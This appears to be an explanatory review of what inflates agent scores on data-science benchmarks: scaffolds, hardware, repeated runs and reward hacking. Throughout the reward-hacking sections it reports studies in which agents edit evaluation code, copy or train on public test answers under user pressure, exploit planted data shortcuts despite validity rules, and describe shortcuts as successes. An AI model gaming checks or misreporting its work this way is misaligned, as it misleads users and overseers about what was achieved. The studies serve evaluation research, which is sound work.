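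The remaining rise is still substantial. AIRA-dojo's 31.6%, from May 2025, is nearly double AIDE's score, and Operand's 39.6%, from October 2025, is more than double. But AIRA-dojo also had a newer language model than AIDE (o3 instead of o1-preview), a different scaffold and a much more powerful graphics card. Operand had the same type of graphics card as AIDE, the same number of processors, the same memory and the same 24 hours, so its 22-point lead can't come from hardware.

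Operand used its own scaffold and ran mainly on GPT-5, with some help from Google, xAI and Anthropic models. These newer models may be better at analysis, or their training data may have included more about the contests, which none of the rules in the table excludes. Operand's result is also harder to verify than AIRA-dojo's. Its developers published the code of its solutions but not the code of the agent, so readers can't check all the information available to the agent during its runs.

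An entry can be missing from the lower rows because it used help or because its developers kept their code private, so those rows don't show that the rest of the rise is fake. The most important example is PiEvolve, whose developers report a medal rate of 61.3% in January 2026 on a single H100 graphics card. Their paper describes neither outside knowledge nor test-set feedback. If that description is complete, almost the whole rise on the main board remains after applying both rules; otherwise, the best clean score in the table is 39.6%. No entry after October 2025 passes both rules on the basis of code, so we can't tell from the table which of these is closer to the truth for the newest agents.

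### Answers and graders within the agent's reach

The leaderboard dispute was about whether developers had built scaffolds that passed test scores to their agents. An agent may also reach the answers or the grader on its own if its workspace allows it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) group the weaknesses that make this possible into eight classes, including graders that share an environment with the agent, reference answers stored where the agent can read them, graders that trust output the agent can change, and agents with more permissions than their task requires.

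Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing tool that uses a coding agent to search a benchmark for such weaknesses. On ten popular benchmarks for software engineering, web browsing, and desktop and terminal work, it found 219 flaws and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. These results show what a deliberate attack on a benchmark can achieve, but they don't measure how many published scores are false. Many of the flaws can be fixed. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

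In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested how often agents do this without being told to. They used three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and classifying the sentiment of sentences. Each run took place in a fresh workspace that contained the training code, the evaluation code and the data. They recorded which files the agent read and changed, and compared the score it reported with one from a trusted copy of the evaluation code. They tried four setups: no protection, scoring with the trusted copy, blocking access to the test data during training, and both protections.

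The first experiment used scripted attacks to test what the protections could stop. With no protection, every attack succeeded. Trusted scoring stopped the agent from changing its score but still let it read the test data, while blocking the test data stopped it from reading the data but still let it change its score. With both protections, none of the 120 attacks per language model succeeded. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the detectors raised no false alarms.

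When ordinary agents were asked to improve the score, without being told any way to cheat, they tried to change the evaluation in 50% of runs and never tried to read the test data. When agents could edit the evaluation code, their reported scores were often well above the true ones. Trusted scoring reduced the share of successful attempts to zero.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to today's agents. Both language models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, are small and old. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, and pooled two types of agent. If one type always edited the script and the other never did, the result would be exactly 50%. For stronger models, Wang and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked their rewards in more than 30% of runs.

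Counts like these can also be too low. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their logs can miss some ways of reading a file, so the agents may have opened test data undetected. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from past evaluations, but warns that its search of the transcripts may have missed others.

For ordinary agents, trusted scoring made the median run 25–31% longer, while blocking the test data alone added only a few per cent. In the control runs, both protections together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the difference to ordinary agents rerunning the evaluation more often, which triggers the extra checks each time.

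## Do agents take shortcuts that lie in the data?

The protections that Atinafu and Cohen tested keep an agent away from the grader and the test answers, but they can't stop it from exploiting a flaw in the data. Suppose a bank wants to predict how much new customers will spend, and the same people appear in both its training set and its test set. An agent can build a model that looks up what each person spent before, and get an excellent test score without opening a forbidden file. The model will do badly on new customers, because it has no record of their spending.

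Prasad and colleagues built the benchmark BAITBENCH to measure how often agents take shortcuts like this one. They generated all the data themselves, so they knew each shortcut and could remove it to measure how agents score without it.

### Three tasks with planted shortcuts

Each task has a training set, a public test set on which the agent can check its score any number of times, and a hidden test set without the shortcut. Every row has 50 numeric features and a target to predict.

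In the entity-overlap task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. Every entity has four rows in the training set and one in the public test set. For a row with features x from entity e, the target is

y = β·x + b_e + noise

The term β·x is the part a model can learn from the features. The offset b_e is a random number specific to each entity and independent of its features. The hidden test set contains only new entities, whose offsets nobody can know.

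As an example with invented constants, suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that learns β perfectly without using a lookup still misses the offset and the noise, so its typical error is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.0. A lookup instead averages the entity's four training targets. Rows from one entity have almost the same features, so this average includes both β·x and the offset, and averaging halves the noise to 0.05. The lookup's error on the public test set is √(0.1² + 0.05²), or about 0.11, which is about nine times smaller. On new entities the lookup is no better than the first model, because its error is at least 1.0, and more if the agent relied on the lookup and never learned β.

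The shortcut reduces error by less in the real task, where β·x accounts for about 40% of the target's variance, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, the error is about 0.77 for a model that doesn't use the shortcut and about 0.50 for a lookup.

The near-duplicate task has no entity labels, but every public test row has four near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. Rows in the hidden test set have no such copies. An agent that copies the target of the closest training row has zero error on the public test set, compared with about 0.8 for a model that doesn't exploit the copies.

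In the no-signal task, the target is a coin flip, so no model can be right more than half the time on new data. An agent can still score higher on the public test set by picking the luckiest of many attempts. The best of 100 independent attempts would score about 78% with 20 public rows, but only about 51% with 20,000. The agent should notice and report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues gave these tasks to seven agents, with instructions to edit one file, run the evaluator, keep any change that improved the public score, and continue until time ran out. The agents could open the file containing the answers to the public test set, but the instructions forbade using those answers except through the evaluator. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained a validity rule, which said that an improvement doesn't count if it appears to depend on "leakage, duplication, entity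 overlap" or another shortcut, and that the agent should discard such a solution and report the problem. Each agent attempted every combination of task, dataset size (100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows) and prompt ten times.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged every run using the agent's code, logs and scores on both test sets. The paper's definition of reward hacking doesn't require intent, so the judges looked for a shortcut in the final solution or for the drop in score that the shortcut would cause.

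### How often did agents take the bait?

Averaged over the two judges, 57.1% of runs were reward hacking:

| Agent's language model | All runs | Without the validity rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
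| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi looks the most careful, but it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its shortcut rate was 46.8%. Prasad and colleagues can't tell whether Kimi made little effort in the 99 runs or its provider returned empty or truncated responses.

The rate was 82.5% on entity overlap, 72.5% on near-duplicates and 16.3% on the coin flips. On the coin flips, agents often read the forbidden answers and used them to compare models, but the judges counted this only if the final solution depended on it, so the low rate doesn't mean that agents followed the rules. Agents also find patterns in noise when they have no answers to read. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for ways to predict investment returns in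 110 samples that contained no signal, and reported success in 16% to 44% of them, depending on the model.

Reward hacking on BAITBENCH became less common with more data, falling from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think larger datasets make the legitimate signal easier to learn. Larger test sets also reduce the effect of luck on the coin flips. The rate didn't fall this way on entity overlap, where the lookup works just as well with any amount of data.

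The validity rule lowered the overall hacking rate by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's rate went up, though this could be chance. Prasad and colleagues also compared pairs of runs in which the same model worked on the same data with and without the rule. The agent hacked both times in 282 pairs, only without the rule in 55, and only with it in 27. In the 282 pairs where it hacked both times, the agent submitted the shortcut despite the rule, but it often described its solution differently. With the rule, the share of these runs in which it presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it questioned the solution's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

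Prasad and colleagues then asked four of the agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and never to keep an invalid one. This didn't help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without.

Agents often had the information they needed to reject the shortcut. In 59.3% of the 681 runs that both judges labeled reward hacking, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its method in writing. In most of those runs, it described the shortcut as a good strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned its solution in 34.7% of its hacked runs, while DeepSeek did so in 1.1%. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified these statements, so the exact shares are uncertain.

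### Did the experiment push agents into it?

The basic prompt set the lowest error as the goal and didn't mention that the model would have to work for new entities. A bank that wants predictions for its existing customers should use their past spending, so an agent could reasonably have assumed its task was of this kind. The instructions also included a sample log with the entry "try target mean by group", though this experiment was marked as discarded. An agent can also take the near-duplicate shortcut by accident, because common methods such as nearest neighbours copy the targets of similar rows. The validity rule removes most of this ambiguity by naming both duplication and entity overlap, so the best evidence is the 54.0% of runs that were reward hacking with the rule in place.

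Telling an agent to improve a score doesn't always produce this result. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus agents improve models on eight datasets. The agents were given a neutral prompt and could see validation scores but not the validation data. The researchers then summarised each winning strategy in as few as 32 tokens (words or word fragments) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The new agent largely matched the original performance. A strategy tailored to particular validation rows wouldn't fit into such a short summary, so the original gains were probably real.

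Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data, and this advantage disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary. Because the prompt and the access changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The summary test would also miss BAITBENCH's entity shortcut, since "predict each entity's average" is short enough to fit in the summary.

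Results from artificial data also may not apply to real work. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have more varied data and subtler shortcuts, but they still call their rates a lower bound on how often agents will inflate a score when they can. That claim is too strong, because their shortcuts were large and easy to find, and agents may take less obvious ones less often. In the team's early trials, several agents worked on training a language model from scratch, and none clearly cheated, even when they were given impossible targets or told that a funding demo depended on the results.

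But agents do find shortcuts that nobody planted. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a language model that proposed features for predicting how well different workflows would perform. One proposed feature was the number of the search round that produced each workflow. Later rounds build on better workflows, so the number predicts performance without measuring anything about a workflow's design. Another proposal added each group's average training score to the test rows, much like BAITBENCH's entity lookup. The researchers noticed and blocked both.

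Because the judges could see the hidden scores, the link between their verdicts and those scores is partly circular. On the two tasks with a numerical target, the median gap between hidden and public error was 1.005 for runs labelled as hacking and 0.012 for the others. Prasad and colleagues call this a check of coherence, not independent validation. They also had every run judged by GLM-5.2, from a model family none of the agents used, and it labelled 59.5% as reward hacking. People labelled 31 runs, chosen mainly because they were difficult, and each of the original judges agreed with 19 of the 25 clear human labels.

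The verdicts on borderline runs are therefore uncertain, but this matters little for measuring inflation, because a program computed the public and hidden scores. A gap of 1.0 between them is clear without a judge. The two judges disagreed most about the coin flips, and without that task the overall rate rises to 77.5%.

### Variables from the future

A more familiar shortcut in real data is to use a variable that nobody would know when making the prediction. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this when predicting which hospital patients will die. The records include each patient's length of stay, procedures and later complications, which all help to predict death but which doctors don't know at admission.

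Bao and colleagues measured performance with two common scores. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve) depends on how many of the patients that a model flags actually die. To get the clean score, they removed the late variables and fitted the same kind of model again:

| Data | What chose the variables | AUPRC with late variables | AUPRC without |
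|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated admissions, about 8% of patients die | a simple search program, 10 runs | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, 0.52% die | an agent with a small Qwen model, 1 run | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Late variables therefore accounted for more than a third of the score on the simulated data and half of it on the hospital data. The search program, which contains no language model, adds whichever variable most improves the validation score. It picked every late variable in all ten runs. An agent that maximises a score and chooses freely among the variables can end up with the same model without any inclination to cheat.

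AUROC can hide most of this inflation. On MIMIC-IV, a public dataset with 430,731 admissions to one hospital, late variables raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07, because few patients die. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a model finds 16 of them by flagging 40 patients. If late variables let it find the same 16 by flagging only 20, the share of flagged patients who die doubles from 40% to 80%. But the share of survivors it flags, which AUROC depends on, falls only from 2.4% to 0.4%.

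Bao and colleagues also ran current agents on the simulated data, with and without an instruction to predict at admission using no later information. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each used a late variable in all ten runs without the instruction and in none of the ten with it. Claude Fable 5.1 didn't use one in any of its three runs under either condition. It confirmed that the late variables would raise the score, then left them out because they wouldn't be available at admission.

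Without the instruction, the prompt asked for the highest AUROC and didn't specify when the prediction would be made. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the use of late variables to an incomplete objective rather than disobedience. A careful analyst would still have asked about the timing or made a sensible assumption, as Claude did. Older models sometimes used late variables even with the instruction. DeepSeek V3 did so in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four. With so few runs, even a result of zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

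Variable names may help agents avoid late variables. A small Qwen model picked late variables in three of five runs with the original names. When Bao and colleagues replaced the names with codes, it picked them in both of the runs that produced a usable answer. That is too few runs to be sure, but it makes sense, because an agent can infer from the name "length of stay" that the variable comes from after admission. An agent may need such names to tell whether its analysis is valid. But names can also let an agent skip the analysis. In Zhang and Li's biology experiment, real gene names led agents to ignore the evidence.

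Nobody has independently checked Bao and colleagues' decisions about which variables are available at admission. Some of these decisions are hard to dispute, such as treating length of stay as unavailable, but others depend on how hospitals record their data.

Benchmark designers can also include such a variable by mistake. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a model that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The task description listed one variable as the scheduled departure time, but it was the actual departure time. All the agents had the same data, so comparisons between them are still fair. But as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out, the scores don't show how well anyone could predict delays in advance.

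Agents in their experiment sometimes exploited the data even without strong pressure to do so. The prompt was fixed, and written rules specified what each file was for. Only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules, either by training on the labelled evaluation file or by computing features from the rows they were about to score, but those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. The best reached an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules and 0.715 for the starting model. Rare violations can therefore determine the reported result if developers report only their best run.

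Those scores came from a hidden test set, so hiding the test set didn't expose the violations. The training flights were from 2005, while both the evaluation file and the hidden test set were from 2006, so training on the evaluation file gave an agent examples from the same year as the test. Hidden test scores exclude the benefit of a shortcut only if the hidden data lack that shortcut, as they do in BAITBENCH.

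### What happens when a user keeps asking for more?

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when users judge their progress by a single number and ask them to try again, as users often do. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs to classify people in census data. They had 600 training examples and 200 public test examples with visible answers, while another 200 examples stayed hidden. After each attempt, the user reported the public accuracy and asked for a higher one. All ten runs reached 100% on the public examples, but average accuracy on the hidden ones stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first exploited the public answers in round 1.4 on average, and Claude in round 3.6.

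Chen and colleagues then built a benchmark of 34 tasks, most of them from Kaggle, with tables, text or images. They ran 13 models three times on each task, for up to 30 rounds per run. By default, the user's messages were demanding, complaining for instance that a score "still isn't good enough". GPT-5.4 checked the code for signs that the agent had exploited the public answers and found them in 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%), including at least one run on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its results section and project page give 403.) GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 92% of a sample of rounds, and most of its errors were missed cases.

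The two main methods were copying the public answers into the predictions and training on them. GPT models mostly copied, and Claude models mostly trained. Either method can produce a high public score, but the hidden score may be anywhere:

| Task and model | Instruction about the public answers | Public score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 1.00 | 0.97 |
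| | explicit ban | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Locating Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | treat them as a held-out test | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The shortcut added only 0.03 to the public score on the Russian task, because the agent also had a good ordinary solution, but on the Japanese task it gave a perfect public score to a model that could not do the task. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the public score alone.

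Chen and colleagues tested the effect of pressure by running four models on three tasks with friendlier or harsher messages. By round 5, a quarter of the runs with friendly messages had exploited the answers, compared with three-quarters under the default pressure. Results on the hidden data also got worse as pressure rose. Runs with insulting messages exploited the answers early less often than runs under the default pressure, but had the worst results on the hidden data. Each pressure level had only 12 runs, so the exact order of the levels is uncertain.

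Telling agents to treat the public answers as a held-out test lowered the number of exploitative runs from 12 of 12 to 9 of 12. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction lowered it to 1 of 12. This ban worked much better than BAITBENCH's validity rule, probably because an agent could comply by leaving the answers alone. To follow the validity rule, an agent must recognise that a pattern in data it is allowed to use is a shortcut, and then give up an improvement it has already found.

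Chen and colleagues also found that models with better hidden scores exploited the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. If this holds more widely, a benchmark that leaves such a shortcut open will inflate better models' scores more, and so exaggerate the gains from one generation to the next.

However, the correlation comes from only 13 models, and part of it reflects the difference between recent GPT and Claude models and older ones such as Llama 3.3, which never exploited the answers. The models that exploited the answers most often weren't the best at the tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of its runs but ranked only slightly above the middle on hidden scores. On BAITBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash, and both differences are small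 enough to be chance. Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Claude model in any of these experiments, left out the late variables even without being told to.

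## How much of a score is due to the scaffold, the hardware and chance?

A score can also change a lot while the language model and the available shortcuts stay the same. In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench in three scaffolds. On the official leaderboard, it won medals in 8.6% of attempts with AIDE, 4.9% with OpenHands and 1.6% with MLAB, about a fivefold difference between best and worst. Changing the model within AIDE made a similar difference, from 3.3% with Llama 3.1, the weakest model they tried, to 17.1% with o1-preview, the strongest.

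### What does a better scaffold add?

AIDE searches through up to 500 candidate programs and scores each one on validation data. *FML-bench* (2026) describes it as alternating between improving the best working program and trying to repair broken ones.

Much of AIDE's advantage may come from working for longer. In OpenHands and MLAB, GPT-4o tended to end its runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. MLAB also tried to read files thousands of lines long, which left the model little room for anything else. All three scaffolds produced valid submissions at similar rates (44% to 55%), so AIDE won more medals mainly because its submissions were better.

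This gain, like others from extra attempts, should carry over to new data if the validation scores are sound, but it doesn't mean GPT-4o understands the data better in AIDE. Chan and colleagues gave each scaffold the same time but not the same number of candidates, so their comparison can't show how much of AIDE's lead would remain if the others had tried as many.

A scaffold can also help without any extra search. In *DSAEval* (2026), three models scored 2% to 11% higher when they could see the charts they had drawn than when they saw only text and tables. Language models awarded the scores, which covered reasoning, code and results. Any analyst would look at a scatter plot, so this seems to be a gain in analysis. But the evidence is thin, because only two of the twelve comparisons have a 90% confidence interval clearly above zero.

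On MLE-bench itself, three results help to separate the model from everything around it. *MARS* (2026) ran the AIRA-dojo scaffold with an older and a newer Gemini model in the same environment, and the leaderboard has an entry for MLEvolve with the newer one:

| Scaffold | Language model | Medal rate, low complexity | Medium complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.9% | 16.7% |
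| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.1% | 29.8% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.3% | 57.9% |

The newer model added 15 points on low-complexity contests and 13 on medium ones. Moving to MLEvolve added another 24 and 28 points, but that step changed the hardware and added MLEvolve's outside knowledge as well as changing the scaffold. *MARS* also ran AIRA-dojo as a baseline for its rival agent. Still, a large part of the recent rise in medal rates seems to come from what developers have built around the model.

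### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95% with one model

Results on CORE-Bench in late 2025 showed how misleading it can be to test models in a single scaffold. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce particular results. The benchmark's developers ran every model in CORE-Agent, a scaffold they had built, to make the comparison fair. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%.

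The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. The developers checked his results for three days and published their account as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The other Claude models changed by different amounts (the 42% for Opus 4.1 comes from the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*):

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
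|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scores 9 points lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code. Whether the newer model appears to be an improvement therefore depends on the scaffold.

Carlini had also found errors in the grading. To allow for rounding and noise, the developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave identical numbers, the range had zero width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions had more than one valid reading. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, marked eight tasks correct, and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. When they built the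 benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

The scaffold added 36 points and the regrading about 17, with no change to the model. The developers regraded only one agent's answers this way, so the 95% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table.

In a follow-up, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 15 faulty tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as results already saved in the files. They repaired or removed these, added new tasks and ran more agents on the resulting 39:

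| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The model developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% |

Agents still scored highly without the known shortcuts, which is good evidence that they can do this work. The scaffold still made a very large difference for GPT-5.4, but it mattered much less for Opus 4.5 than it had before, though the models' reasoning settings varied somewhat between scaffolds. In 2025 the developers suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might hold back more capable models. That now seems doubtful as a general explanation, because Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent.

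In Nadgir and colleagues' logs, GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from pictures of charts when it ran in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where it usually read the numbers from the code's output. On one task in CORE-Agent, broken links had left the data folder empty, and GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 also found broken links there, but it repaired them, ran the analysis and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 got the right answer too in Codex CLI, where it had the data and fixed a crash. A model can therefore score low because of a setup fault that another model works around.

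A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of its three scaffolds.

Switching to a specialised scaffold doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds by the length of task a model can handle, measured in human working time. Claude Code did no better than METR's default scaffold with Opus 4.5, although it had helped the same model a lot on CORE-Bench, and Codex did no better than the default with GPT-5. On biological data, however, *SpatialBench* (2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 38% in a basic scaffold, 48% in Claude Code and 62% in a scaffold from LatchBio, the company behind the benchmark.

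### How much does each part explain?

To separate the model from the scaffold, researchers need to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticDataBench*, did this for 344 data-science tasks from 15 fields, including lending and healthcare:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 47.1% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
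| DA-Agent | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Claude Code | 40.9% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| Codex | 39.9% | 48.8% | 31.6% |

Each model comes first in at least one scaffold. In an analysis of variance of these twelve scores, the model accounts for 7% of the variation and the scaffold for 25%. Another 67% reflects both how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold and chance.

Some of the mismatches have little to do with data analysis. Claude often stopped early in Codex without producing a solution. In Smolagents, Claude and Kimi sometimes omitted the tags that the scaffold requires around code, so it couldn't read their programs. Fixing such a problem can raise the score by several points without changing the analysis.

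These shares depend heavily on what a study includes. Without the Codex row, the model accounts for about a third of the variation, the scaffold for a fifth and the pairing of the two for just under half. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different split, based on more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. The model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation the study could explain, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. But the study compared just two scaffolds, both simple loops, and three models of very different strength, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model was likely to matter more.

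Studies with a wider range of models also tend to find that the model matters most. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers eight models and four scaffolds across many agent benchmarks, and the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. For software engineering, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the pairing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the gap between two coding scaffolds shrank from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude. If data science follows the same pattern, scaffolds will matter less over time. However, GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between scaffolds on CORE-Bench shows that a recent model can still depend on its scaffold.

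Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked a more practical question: if one model ranks above another, would it still do so with other tasks and scaffolds? They estimate the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = M / (M + T/n + P/s + E/(n × s))

where n is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models that persists everywhere, T is how much their relative strength varies by task, P is how much it varies by scaffold, and E is everything else. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would hold, and 0 means that it is all noise.

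Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × s) but does not change P/s. If M and P are equal, the reliability with one scaffold cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks are used. With four scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

Across nine agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a model with its scaffold), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. CORE-Bench had the highest agreement between scaffolds, so the reversal between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 may be unusual even there. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

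A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for choosing a complete agent even when it doesn't reliably show which model is the better analyst.

### Hardware and time

Extra hardware made little difference to the agents of 2024. GPT-4o in AIDE won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a graphics card, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two cards and found that the agent never tried to use the second.

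Extra time helped more. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24 and up to 5,000 candidates instead of 500. It won many of its medals in the first few hours. Its medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with one that looked better only on its validation data.

PiEvolve, a stronger agent, gained more points from less extra time. On Chan and colleagues' leaderboard, it scores 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24, on the same hardware. Proportionally, both agents' scores rose by 17% or 18% with each doubling of time. Two agents are too few to establish a rule, and more time doesn't help every agent. In the AIRA2 experiment, agents that relied on their own validation did not improve with two extra days.

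Scores also rose with running time in *ScienceFlow* (2026), whose agent had won a medal in 35 of the 75 contests by the fourth hour and in 54 by the end. A contest counted if any of several runs won a medal. Stopping the agent at four hours would have made it look much weaker, even though its skill was the same.

Leaderboard entries used hardware ranging from a single V100 graphics card to two H100s, which can compute up to seven times as fast by one outside estimate. A high score doesn't require powerful hardware, since Claude Opus 5 scored 72.4% on a single A10. But when two entries a few points apart used different hardware, the gap is weak evidence that the higher-scoring agent is better.

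### Repeated attempts

The same agent can win a medal in one run and miss it in the next. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview in AIDE 16 times on each contest. It won medals in 16.9% of single attempts, but with eight attempts per contest it would have won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests. GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, so a developer who counted the best of six runs could make GPT-4o look as good as a single run of o1-preview.

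The rise from 16.9% to 34.1% also shows how much of the outcome is luck. If o1-preview had the same 16.9% chance in every contest, and its attempts were independent, eight attempts would win at least one medal in

1 − (1 − 0.169)⁸ ≈ 77%

of contests. The real figure is less than half of that, so the chances must differ greatly between contests. For example, suppose the agent always wins a medal in 7 of the 75 contests, has a 30% chance in 20 and never wins in the other 48. Its medal rate would be 17.3% with one attempt and 34.5% with eight, close to the real figures. Other mixtures would fit too, but in any of them most outcomes are nearly fixed and a minority vary from run to run.

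That minority is enough to change the ranking of similar agents. o1-preview's average over 16 runs has a standard error of 0.6 points on the leaderboard and 1.1 in the paper. Multiplying by √16 gives the standard deviation across single runs, which is 2.4 points using the leaderboard's figure and 4.4 using the paper's. If two equally good agents varied that much and each had one run, their scores would differ by more than about 3 points (leaderboard) or 6 points (paper) a third of the time.

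The problem is worse on the 22 low-complexity contests, where one medal is worth 4.5 points. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) treats gaps of less than 5 points on these contests as noise. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.5 raised an agent's medal rate from 81.8% to 86.4%, which is one extra medal. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) ran its scaffold three times. The scaffold beat the best rival using the same model by 4.6 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 16.7 with GLM-5. The 4.6-point lead could easily be luck, but the 16.7-point lead amounts to three or four medals per run.

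Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs. With a spread of 2.4 to 4.4 points, three runs per agent can reliably distinguish agents only if their scores differ by about 4 to 7 points. Distinguishing agents 3 points apart would take roughly 6 to 18 runs each. A single run over all 75 contests can use 1,800 hours of graphics-card time, which helps explain why developers often publish results from only one run.

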